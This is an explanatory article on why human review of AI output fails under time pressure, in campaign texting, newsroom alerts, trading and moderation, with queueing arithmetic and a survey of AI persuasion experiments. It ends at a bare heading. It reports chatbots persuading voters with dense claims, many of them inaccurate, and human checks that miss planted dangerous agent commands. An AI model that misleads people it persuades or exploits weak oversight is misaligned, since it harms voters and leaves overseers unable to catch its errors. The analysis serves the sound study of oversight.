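# Human review under time pressure in AI-driven campaigns, newsrooms, trading and content moderation

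## What a review step is and the ways it fails

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has written, or is about to do, while that person can still affect the result. Organisations that use AI to text voters, draft news alerts, trade or moderate social media often promise such a check, usually calling it a "human in the loop". The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that both the AI Act and the data protection rules for EU institutions provide for human intervention in automated decisions. It also warns against assuming that oversight solves every problem.

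Human reviewers struggle to keep pace with AI. A language model can draft a reply in a second or two, but a person needs longer to read it and longer still to find out whether it is true. How this affects the review depends a good deal on when in the process it happens, which is easiest to see by following a single message.

### One reply, from draft to voter

In spring 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million people in Wisconsin before a state Supreme Court election, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The texts invited voters the group had identified as undecided to ask questions of a virtual assistant it had built with the startup Convos. Over 10,000 wrote back. If one of them asked whether there was still time to register, the answer would reach that voter through a persuasion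 pipeline, which is the series of steps for drafting, checking, targeting and sending a message meant to change minds or behaviour, with AI doing one or more of the steps.

Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how a client feeds candidate biographies, policies and event details into the Convos system to train an AI agent (an AI system that carries out actions itself, here sending texts). If the material gives an old registration date, a staff member who reads it over can fix the date before any voter asks about it. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the assistant draws only on what the client supplied. This makes the early reading very important, since the client approves the material and the software writes the sentences later.

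Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person writes and sends the opening text in almost all cases, and that the AI steps in when the recipient engages. So a person has certainly read the opening text, which is the same for everybody.

Once the model has drafted an answer to our voter's question, the review step is the point at which a person can stop or change it before it goes out. Carroll advertises replies "within 30 seconds, in any language", and told Deseret News (2026) that voters get an answer "immediately", which leaves little time for anyone to check it. Other services keep a person at this step. CallHub's *Peer-to-Peer Texting* describes a platform where software matches the voter's question to a saved reply and shows it to a staff member or volunteer, who approves and sends it. The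 company's illustration shows a voter asking about the registration deadline, with a date in the suggested reply and a Send button next to it. A reviewer can catch a wrong date by knowing the deadline or looking it up, but may well miss it when pressing Send for the two-hundredth time that evening.

Once the text is on the voter's phone, staff can still read the conversation and send a correction. Carroll told Deseret News that campaigns also receive detailed information on which questions and frustrations come up most, but staff could not tell just from a count of registration questions that people were given the wrong date. Someone with the right permissions can also switch the assistant off, which protects later voters but doesn't help the one who already received the text.

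### Before release, after release, and over a running system

These opportunities to intervene fall into three kinds of review, and the word "oversight" often covers all of them.

In review before release, a person decides on an item before it takes effect. For example, Reuters has an in-house tool called Fact Genie that scans press releases and suggests news alerts, but a human editor must approve any publication, according to WAN-IFRA's *From call centres to newsroom tools* (2025). Strictly speaking, only this kind of review contains a review step.

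Review after release means reading what has already gone out, usually a sample of it. The EDPS checklist gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs. The reviewer can then correct the record or get the system repaired, but cannot unsend anything.

The supervisor of a running system watches it act and can halt it, but does not judge single items. In its checklist, the EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority and asks that operators be able to use it without fear of reprisal. The power is blunt, and using it depends on noticing that something is wrong, which is difficult. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that a person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes this passage.

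The EDPS instead distinguishes between oversight before a system's deployment, in real time, and after a decision. It regards real-time oversight as the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. That is right, but "real time" covers both an editor who sees and approves every alert and a supervisor who watches a stream of alerts and sees only what the screen happens to show.

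Some products mix these kinds of review. IONCandidate, a texting service launched in June 2026, answers voters in the candidate's voice, and the announcement from Subtext, one of the two companies behind it, advertises that it needs no "manual oversight". Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, reports that it routes more sensitive or complex exchanges to human staff. Both descriptions can be true, because ordinary replies go out unread and the software picks the ones that a person sees. The human check can therefore be no better than the software's sorting. The EDPS says it is a flawed assumption that automated systems will hand over unusual cases, because they are often poor at detecting their own limits, and even one that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on.

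The reviewer's job and the time available for it vary by trade. In a campaign, a staff member or volunteer reads a suggested reply and sends, edits or drops it, within half a minute at most if the campaign wants to match the response times automated services advertise. A newsroom editor compares suggested alerts with the press release behind them and approves the good ones. At Reuters, this should happen within 30 seconds of the release arriving, according to Chris Peters of Reuters in WAN-IFRA's *From lab to newsroom* (2025). In automated trading, orders can leave in fractions of a second and nobody reads them first, so a trader or risk manager sets limits in advance, watches positions and alarms, and shuts the program down if necessary. Content moderators look at posts that software has flagged and, according to the EDPS, must judge within seconds whether each one is harmful.

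### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who can see the item clearly and has the power to stop it may not really check it. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a programme that her group at the University of Illinois ran with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. Designers had put automated aids into cockpits to reduce human error, but the researchers suspected that the aids also made new errors possible, and they distinguished two kinds.

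A commission error is accepting wrong machine advice. Suppose a tool reads a company's results and proposes a headline saying profit rose 12%, while the press release on the same screen says it fell 12%. If the editor approves the headline, Skitka counts that as a commission error, whether the editor didn't look at the press release or looked and accepted the tool's version anyway.

A reviewer makes an omission error by missing a problem that the machine did not flag. The same tool might propose three accurate alerts about earnings and none about the chief executive's resignation, which the company has buried on page nine. The editor publishes the three alerts and misses the resignation. In a campaign, voters sometimes ask to be left alone without using the standard keyword, and a volunteer who relies on the software to mark such requests will keep texting the voters whose requests it missed.

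Careful reading of the machine's suggestions prevents only one of these errors. An editor could check every proposed alert against its source, word by word, and still never learn about the resignation. To find it, the editor has to read the press release as if there were no tool, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Researchers do not fully agree on how to classify these failures. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, note that the literature had mostly treated automation bias separately from "complacency", a slackening of attention that they link to operators handling several competing tasks. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, acknowledge the dispute and use the two terms interchangeably. Recent work on language models also uses the term "overreliance", which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues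 (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define as a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. The distinction is useful here because a reviewer who distrusts a tool may still approve whatever it produces when time is short.

### Skipped, nominal, late

Review can fail because nobody does it. Sometimes the system is designed that way, as with IONCandidate's ordinary replies. Sometimes the rules require a check and staff skip it on a bad day. *Skipped* review is fairly easy to detect, since no record shows that anyone approved the item.

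Nominal review exists on paper but would not stop a bad item. It is harder to spot because its records can look perfect, with a name and a time beside every approval. Wagner and colleagues (2025) list questions for telling it apart from real review: what options the reviewer has, what data, whether there is enough time, and what liability attaches to the decision. Without good answers, the reviewer is a rubber stamp. A high approval rate (the share of all items the reviewer lets through) doesn't show that a review is nominal, since a careful reviewer of mostly good items also approves nearly everything. The more useful measure is the catch rate, the share of bad items the reviewer stops.

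Requiring a person to act does not ensure that they use judgement, as a dispute over American texting law shows. Federal law restricts texts sent by automatic dialling equipment without the recipient's consent. In the FCC's *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020), a bureau of the US communications regulator held that a platform falls outside the restriction if a person has to send each message by hand, however many messages go out. Consumer groups had objected that with such volumes the individual's part was "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless". Asking whether a person presses the button makes sense when interpreting a statute about dialling equipment, but it would be nearly worthless as a test of review. CallHub says a single sender can send several hundred opening messages an hour, and a volunteer could keep that up without reading any of them.

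Nominal review can also have causes other than haste. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and client advisers had the formal authority to override it. The EDPS describes heavy workloads, but also limited training, unclear guidelines and local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. More time per case would not have helped an adviser whose manager forbade overrides.

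The remaining failure is late review. Even a competent, attentive reviewer may find an error only after it has caused harm, such as when a voter has missed the deadline or a false headline has moved the market. Whether a delay is too long depends on the item. For example, an hour's delay doesn't matter for a fundraising email that goes out tomorrow.

### Three causes that pass for one

When people say that AI is too fast for human review, they may mean any of three things.

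Deadline pressure means having too little time for an item, even when no others are waiting. Fact Genie takes up to five of Reuters's 30 seconds, so an editor has roughly 25 left to read, compare and decide. Some financial alerts now appear within six to eight seconds, according to a Nieman Lab article that Roush (2026) quotes. In remarks reproduced by Talking Biz News, Reuters's editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, says the agency does not send such material out until a human is looking. If that rule covers the six-second alerts, the human has only a few seconds to check them.

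Load means that more items arrive than reviewers can handle at their normal pace, even if no single item is urgent. In *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, published in Campaigns & Elections, Carroll describes a few staff members who cope easily with the early replies, until hundreds become thousands and the team can't keep up. He sells the automated alternative, so he has a motive to make the queue sound hopeless, but the mechanism is real whether or not his account is reliable. Load also tends to cause other problems. Staff may speed up to clear the queue and so create deadline pressure for themselves, keep their pace and review items late, or approve items in batches. CallHub offers a bulk function for this last approach, which sends one templated reply to any number of selected conversations.

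Habituation happens when a reviewer pays less attention because item after item has been fine. It can happen without time pressure or a backlog. An editor with a free afternoon who has approved 300 correct alerts will probably read the 301st less closely than the first. A more accurate tool produces longer runs of correct alerts, which gives habituation more opportunity to develop.

The causes need different treatment. Extra staff will shorten a queue but won't lengthen a 30-second deadline, and neither more staff nor a longer deadline does much for an editor whose attention has lapsed. The EDPS checklist reflects this, with separate entries for realistic timeframes, a maximum workload per shift, and rotation between tasks "to avoid habituation". Writers on the subject are often less careful to separate them. Ibrahim and colleagues combine deadline pressure and workload when they warn that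 even skilled professionals may accept plausible errors if they lack "adequate time or resourcing". The founder of BattlegroundAI, a tool that drafts campaign ads, also combines the two. In *‘Hundreds of Ads in Minutes’* she insists that "nothing is automated" and that campaign staff are meant to approve the copy, but allows that a client might not have much time or a huge team.

Much of the dispute over whether speed ruins human review arises because studies measure different causes. An experiment that puts a countdown on each question measures deadline pressure. One that raises the rate at which items arrive measures load, and one that gives participants a second task measures something close to it. A long session with a machine that is almost always right measures habituation. Observations of people at work usually mix all three, because they occur together on occasions such as a busy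 election night. A laboratory finding that countdowns make little difference would therefore not show how moderators perform when their queue never empties.

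## How much a reviewer can check: the arithmetic

Whether reviewers can keep up with an AI system depends on how many items arrive in an hour, how many minutes a proper check takes, and how many people are checking. The reviewers' utilisation is the minutes of checking that arrive each hour divided by the minutes they have available. If a newsroom tool proposes 24 alerts an hour and each needs 4 minutes, 96 minutes of work arrive every hour. Two editors have 120 minutes between them, so their utilisation is 80%, while a single editor's would be 160%.

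In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition as V × L ≤ C, meaning that volume times the load per item must not exceed capacity. Beyond that point, some items go unread or each gets a less thorough reading. The load per item is easy to overlook because organisations tend to count items. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and ten pages to one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references, each of which counts as one application. A campaign that counts messages will likewise miss the extra review work if its chatbot starts writing longer ones.

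### Delay near the limit

It would be natural to think that any utilisation below 100% is fine. But items arrive unevenly, and a reviewer who had nothing to do at two o'clock cannot use that time on the burst that arrives at half past. For a single reviewer, the simplest model in queueing theory gives:

average time in the system = review time / (1 − utilisation)

Time in the system covers both the wait and the review itself. The model assumes that items arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, and that review times vary a good deal, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that every item stays in the queue until the reviewer gets to it. With reviews that average 4 minutes, one person can handle at most 15 items an hour, and the formula gives these results:

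| Items arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 14.25 | 95% | 80 minutes | 19 |
| 14.85 | 99% | 400 minutes | 99 |
| 15 or more | 100% or more | no steady state | keeps growing |

From the first row to the third, the number of items rises by less than a quarter, but the delay becomes twenty times as long. These are long-run averages, and a queue at 99% takes far longer than one shift to settle, so the delay measured on a single day will probably not be 400 minutes. A reviewer this close to the limit has almost no spare time to clear the backlog from a bad hour. Above the limit, the backlog grows even on a good day. At 20 items an hour, about 40 are waiting after eight hours, and the newest of them will wait another 160 minutes.

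The assumption about review times matters too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

average wait = [utilisation / (1 − utilisation)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × average review time

Here c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). A value of 1 gives the simple model. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, c² would be 0 and the average time in the system at 95% utilisation would fall from 80 minutes to 42.

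AI drafts can also raise c², because most need only a quick check but a few contain errors that reviewers miss and that take a long time to repair later. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo that uses invented values, a manual task takes an hour, with little variation, and an AI-assisted task takes 0.85 hours on average, with a lot of variation. If a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the AI-assisted team, even though the AI-assisted team spends less time per task. The AI-assisted team has the shorter wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, at which point the manual team is close to overload.

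Items get through review faster when reviewers share a queue. In the simple model, an item takes about 11 minutes with ten reviewers sharing one queue at 95% utilisation, compared with 80 minutes for a lone reviewer at the same utilisation, because a shared queue makes an item wait only when all ten are busy. Large teams can therefore run closer to the limit of 100% utilisation than small ones, but sharing a queue doesn't raise that limit.

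### Five ways out

When more work arrives than reviewers can handle, an organisation can let items wait, skip some, rush the checks, add reviewers or send them fewer items. Tools that shorten a proper check count as adding reviewers because they also raise capacity. An organisation that promises a person will check everything promptly and carefully, while volume rises and staffing stays flat, will still have to do at least one of these five things.

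*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. If the load exceeds that limit, the system has to add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The listed options do not include having reviewers work faster. The framework does allow automated rules to handle low-risk, reversible actions, so that people review only the rest. Deciding in advance what people won't review is much better than leaving unread whatever arrives late in the shift.

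Naito argues that hiring reviewers and sending fewer items are not equivalent, because hiring raises capacity once while the load may keep growing. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity offsets 2.6 years of growth. A permanent 95% cut in the load offsets only 11.4 years, whereas a binding cap on submissions stops the growth in volume. The mathematics is sound, but Naito describes the capacity constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument also concerns fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone may submit. A campaign, by contrast, decides how many voters to text, so it can always reduce the replies to a number its staff can read, though it would give up some of the reach for which it presumably bought the software.

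### What hurrying does to the catch rate

Reviewers can hurry without extra budget or anyone's permission, so they probably do when nobody decides how to handle the workload. In any service whose quality rises with the time spent on each customer, more care for one customer means a longer wait for the others, as Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan describe in *Quality–Speed Conundrum*.

*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the leading family of models of how people make decisions under time pressure. In these models, a person takes in noisy evidence piece by piece, keeps a running total, and decides when the total reaches a threshold on one side or the other. A high threshold takes longer to reach but gives the noise time to average out. Someone in a hurry lowers the threshold and decides sooner, on less evidence, so a few misleading pieces are enough to cause a mistake.

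*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) explains that when people choose how long to spend on a decision, their faster decisions can be more accurate, because they may stop early on easy cases. The trade-off between speed and accuracy appears when somebody else sets the time. A manager who finds few errors among a reviewer's ten-second approvals has therefore learned little about how many there would be if every approval had to take ten seconds.

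Bartolucci and Vivo describe the effect of review time with a curve. The chance that an error survives a review of length r is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance with no review at all, p∞ is the part that no amount of reading would remove, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute helps, but less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer with unlimited time would catch 90% of bad items, and that each minute of checking finds about 39% of the catchable errors still left. The catch rate is then 78% after four minutes, 57% after two and 35% after one.

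On this curve, hurrying is better than skipping. If a reviewer has twice as many items as they can properly check, spending two minutes on each gives a catch rate of 57%, while spending four minutes on half and skipping the rest gives 39%. But the curve assumes that checking can catch problems from the first second. If the reviewer spends the first 90 seconds on each item reading the message and opening the source, and catches nothing in that time, skipping is better. Two minutes on each item then gives 20%, and four minutes on half gives 32%. Reviewers who have to look things up should therefore probably check fewer items, but check them properly, especially if they can pick out the risky ones.

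A reviewer may also have good reasons to leave some drafts unread. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so the reviewer should open a draft only if the perceived chance of an error exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the cost of delay and falls with the reviewer's skill and the damage an escaped error would do. In one of their worked cases, risky drafts become more common, the queue gets more congested, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong would now go out unread. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, had reached a similar result for diagnostic services, where the best policy under congestion is sometimes to decide against what the tests indicate.

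"Best" here means the smallest losses as estimated by whoever does the calculation. A campaign that will never hear from the voter who missed the registration deadline may put the damage of a wrong date close to zero, and by the same calculation its best choice is then to check almost nothing.

People do not follow the theory closely. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped checking too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long, so they did worse than they could have on both accuracy and delay. This is some reason to doubt that reviewers drop their standards as soon as a queue forms, and to expect long queues to get longer.

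The best field evidence on hurried review comes from patent examination. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual US examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Certain promotions cut an examiner's time per application by 10 to 15%, and supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. The share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points over a series of promotions that cut the time roughly in half.

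Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, so we can't use the size of the effect to estimate what happens to a volunteer with 20 seconds. The direction may well be the same, though. An examiner who cannot give reasons for a rejection has to grant the patent, so time pressure leads to approvals rather than random mistakes. A reviewer with a Send button is in much the same position, because they can send with one click but have to explain an objection.

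### Ten thousand conversations a day

Suppose a campaign's chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a day and writes six replies in each, and the campaign wants a person to read every reply before it goes out. This is a large operation, since the Wisconsin assistant heard from just over 10,000 voters in total. The figures of six replies a conversation, 294 words a reply and about 37 fact-checkable claims a conversation come from the persuasion experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The number of conversations is an assumption. The reading speed of 240 words a minute is also an assumption, but a safe one, because *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and found an average of 238 for English non-fiction.

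The chatbot then writes 60,000 replies a day, or 17.64 million words. Reading them takes 1,225 hours, which would occupy 153 people for eight hours without a break. If reviewers spend a more realistic 80% of their shift reading, the campaign would need about 190.

These figures cover only reading. Checking whether the claims are true takes longer, and nobody has measured the time per claim in this setting. At an assumed 2 minutes per claim, checking 37 claims adds 74 minutes to each conversation and 12,333 hours to each day. With reading included, the daily total is about 13,560 hours, or nearly 1,700 full shifts.

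Reading faster would not save the campaign much time. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Brysbaert, and even at 300 the job takes 980 hours. The review article *So Much to Read, So Little Time* concludes that people are unlikely to double their speed and understand a text as well. Smaller increases look more feasible. In *Is there a Speed-Accuracy Trade-off in Reading?* (Schwalm, 2025), native speakers kept up their comprehension at 150% of their normal pace, while people reading in a second language lost it much sooner. But even the native speakers spent less time rereading implausible words as the pace rose, and those are the words a reviewer is supposed to stop at.

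Checking each distinct claim only once would save much more time, because a chatbot that argues for one candidate all day is bound to repeat itself. If nine claims in ten were repeats and staff could recognise them instantly, checking would fall to 1,233 hours, about as long as the reading. Shorter replies would also reduce the work. With 50 words a reply and 12 claims a conversation, which may be closer to ordinary texting, reading would take 208 hours and checking 4,000.

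These savings help less with the deadline. A 294-word reply takes 73 seconds to read, so even with more reviewers, none could read it in full and send it within the 30 seconds that Convos advertises. A 50-word reply takes 12 or 13 seconds, which leaves a reviewer time to notice a date that looks wrong but hardly enough to look it up.

### Why an approval rate proves little

An organisation that has cut its checking to fit these limits will want to know whether the review still works. The approval rate is the figure it is most likely to have, because the software records every click.

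A reviewer stops some of the bad items and some of the good ones. The bad items stopped, as a share of everything that arrives, are the prevalence (the share of items that are bad before review) times the catch rate. The good items stopped are the remaining share times the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good items the reviewer stops. The reviewer approves everything else:

approval rate = 1 − [prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

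Take 10,000 items with a prevalence of 1%, so that 100 are bad and 9,900 are good, and compare three reviewers:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Bad items stopped | Good items stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 100% | 2% | 100 | 198 | 97.0% |
| Catches few | 13.6% | 2.9% | about 14 | 287 | 97.0% |
| Stops items at random | 3% | 3% | 3 | 297 | 97.0% |

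The first reviewer lets no bad items through. The second lets through 86, so 0.9% of the released items are bad, barely below the 1% among the items that arrived. The third has not read anything. The three look the same on an approval report, because when 1% of items are bad, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, and a small change in false alarms can hide that.

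Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and that a separate group of paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The 1% prevalence and the false-alarm rates are assumptions. The 97% approval rate alone would be consistent with excellent review.

An approval rate can prove that review is failing. A reviewer who approves 97% of items stops only 3%, so if 20% of the items are bad, the reviewer catches at most 15% of the bad ones. This calculation requires knowing what share of the items are bad, which means somebody has to check a sample independently and carefully.

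Changes in the rate can also be informative if the mix of items stays the same. Frakes and Wasserman could learn from rising grant rates because patent examiners received applications more or less at random, before and after promotion. But the rise alone could have meant that hurried examiners were wrongly rejecting fewer good applications. Frakes and Wasserman therefore checked how the same inventions fared at the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application, and found that the promotions were associated with a lower success rate there.

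The number of errors that reviewers report is also an unreliable guide to how well they are checking. As Naito points out, it equals the volume of items times the prevalence of errors times the catch rate, so it falls both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop looking. To tell which has happened, an organisation needs to measure the catch rate, most directly by slipping known bad items into the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

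## Experiments on persuasion: why speed and volume pay

A campaign that measures its catch rate may find that its reviewers need more time for each message. Whether it gives them that time will depend partly on how much it would lose by slowing down. Two large sets of experiments, both led by Kobi Hackenburg of the Oxford Internet Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suggest it could lose a good deal. Chatbots seem to persuade people by quickly giving them a lot of information, which takes time to check.

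### Debaters against a chatbot

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose word and claim counts went into the staffing calculation above, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. They preregistered each one, filing the analysis plan before collecting data. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between the two groups.

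Among the human persuaders, random online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The AI beat every human group, by between 4.6 and 8.2 points. In the fourth experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more.

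The AI's replies were also longer and faster, averaging 294 words and appearing in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The second experiment tested whether these differences mattered. Forty-three debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that could show them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The researchers also added a restricted AI that had to write about as little as the debaters and take about as long.

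| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 points lower |

The restriction eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the lead came from claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. People's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned were each about 12 points lower with the restricted AI, while their ratings of feeling understood were only 7 points lower. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

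The table gives some reason for caution, though, because the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The debaters' figure of about 5 claims is calculated from the reported effect of coaching, which added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Either each claim is more persuasive when it comes from a person than from an AI, or something other than claims also affects persuasion.

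### What a pause would cost

The restricted AI was both briefer and slower, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of length and speed. Nobody received long replies after a human-length wait, or short replies immediately. The results therefore can't show how much a pause for review alone would reduce persuasion. If the claims account for most of the persuasion, a 294-word reply that arrives 90 seconds late should keep most of its effect, because it still contains all its claims. But the researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages leave readers less opportunity to think of counterarguments, and a wait might restore some of that opportunity.

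Other research on delay deals with chatbots that aren't trying to persuade anyone. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 324,029 conversations on a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Congestion made some answers arrive later than others of the same length. The delay had no detectable effect on which answer visitors preferred, but each doubling of the wait in the first exchange cut the share who asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, going from 15 seconds to two minutes, which is three doublings, would lower the share from roughly 22% to 18%. Most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of waits, so the figure for a two-minute wait could be quite different.

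Shorter waits seem to have less effect. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds in a laboratory experiment and found that people used the chatbot in much the same way at each speed, although one participant reported putting more into a prompt to avoid waiting again.

A campaign that added a short pause would thus probably lose some conversations, with little effect on the rest. The pause also wouldn't allow much checking. The restricted AI made about two claims in each of its six replies per conversation. At the two minutes per claim assumed in the staffing calculation, a reviewer would need about four minutes per reply, but this AI, writing at human speed, waited only 92 seconds.

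### More claims, more mistakes

The evidence on claim density comes from an earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants, with anyone who took part in two of them counted twice. Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

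The researchers then had an AI model with web search check 466,769 claims and score each from 0 to 100. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' fairly lenient threshold for accuracy. Some models were much less accurate when told to supply facts. For the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. GPT-4.5 dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers also tried a method that generates at least a dozen replies and sends the one that a second model predicts will be most persuasive. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced accuracy by 2.2 points.

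In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation contained 22.1 claims on average and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. A reviewer would therefore have between six and seven inaccurate claims to catch per conversation, instead of about one.

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented facts, its claims became a little less accurate and no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the falsehoods may appear because a model asked for more and more information eventually runs out of reliable facts and falls back on weaker ones. If this is right, a reviewer could replace every false claim with a true one and the message would be just as persuasive, but the review would take a long time.

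The paper appeared in *Science* in December 2025 with the same main findings, including the loss of accuracy, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Later experiments support some of these findings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the same fact-heavy instruction to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and had it talk to British adults about 60 issues on which the earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. Support for the policies rose by 12.6 points over the conversation. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on the model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that some of their AI persuaders were more accurate on average than the human ones and others far less accurate. Choosing an accurate model only partly helps reviewers. If only 5% of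 the 37 claims in a conversation are wrong, the reviewer still has to find about two errors among 35 correct claims.

Later evidence gives less support to the link between claims and persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) took a fact-heavy instruction from the 2025 experiments and tested it on 19,145 Americans, using two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It made Anthropic's Claude models more persuasive but OpenAI's much less so. GPT-5 shifted the share of people on its side by 20 points with the plain instruction and by 11 with the fact-heavy one. Conversations with more sources and numbers changed opinion no more than others, while those with more calls to action changed it considerably more. They rated how prominent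 the evidence was and did not count claims, so they haven't tested claim density directly. Still, piling up facts looks like one good way for a chatbot to persuade people, though for some models it isn't the best.

### What review would take away

None of these experiments had a human review the chatbot's messages before voters saw them, so the effect of review on persuasion has to be inferred. If claims make messages persuasive, and each claim takes time to check, a campaign that reviews its messages properly has to send fewer claims, send them later or pay for more reviewers. Sending fewer claims or sending them later probably gives up part of the chatbot's advantage. The loss should be smaller with a model that persuades mainly through calls to action, as GPT-5 seems to, because there is less to check.

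Suppose a campaign has 1,000 hours for checking claims, again at two minutes each. That is enough for about 810 conversations with the unrestricted AI or 2,500 with the restricted one. The unrestricted AI moves opinion by nearly 14 points per conversation and the restricted one by nearly 10, so the 2,500 short conversations would shift opinion roughly twice as much in total. A campaign that checks every claim should therefore keep its chatbot's replies short, while one that checks nothing does better with long replies, the kind that most need review.

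There is little sign that false claims make voters harder to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found no evidence that AI assistants were more persuasive when they argued for true answers than for false ones.

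This gives campaigns an incentive to drop review even if nobody wants to mislead voters. If a campaign compares a reviewed chatbot with an unreviewed one by how far each moves opinion, the unreviewed one will probably do better, and the result won't show how many voters it misinformed. False claims may still lead to bad press or a lawsuit, but only if somebody notices them.

### Short conversations and approved facts

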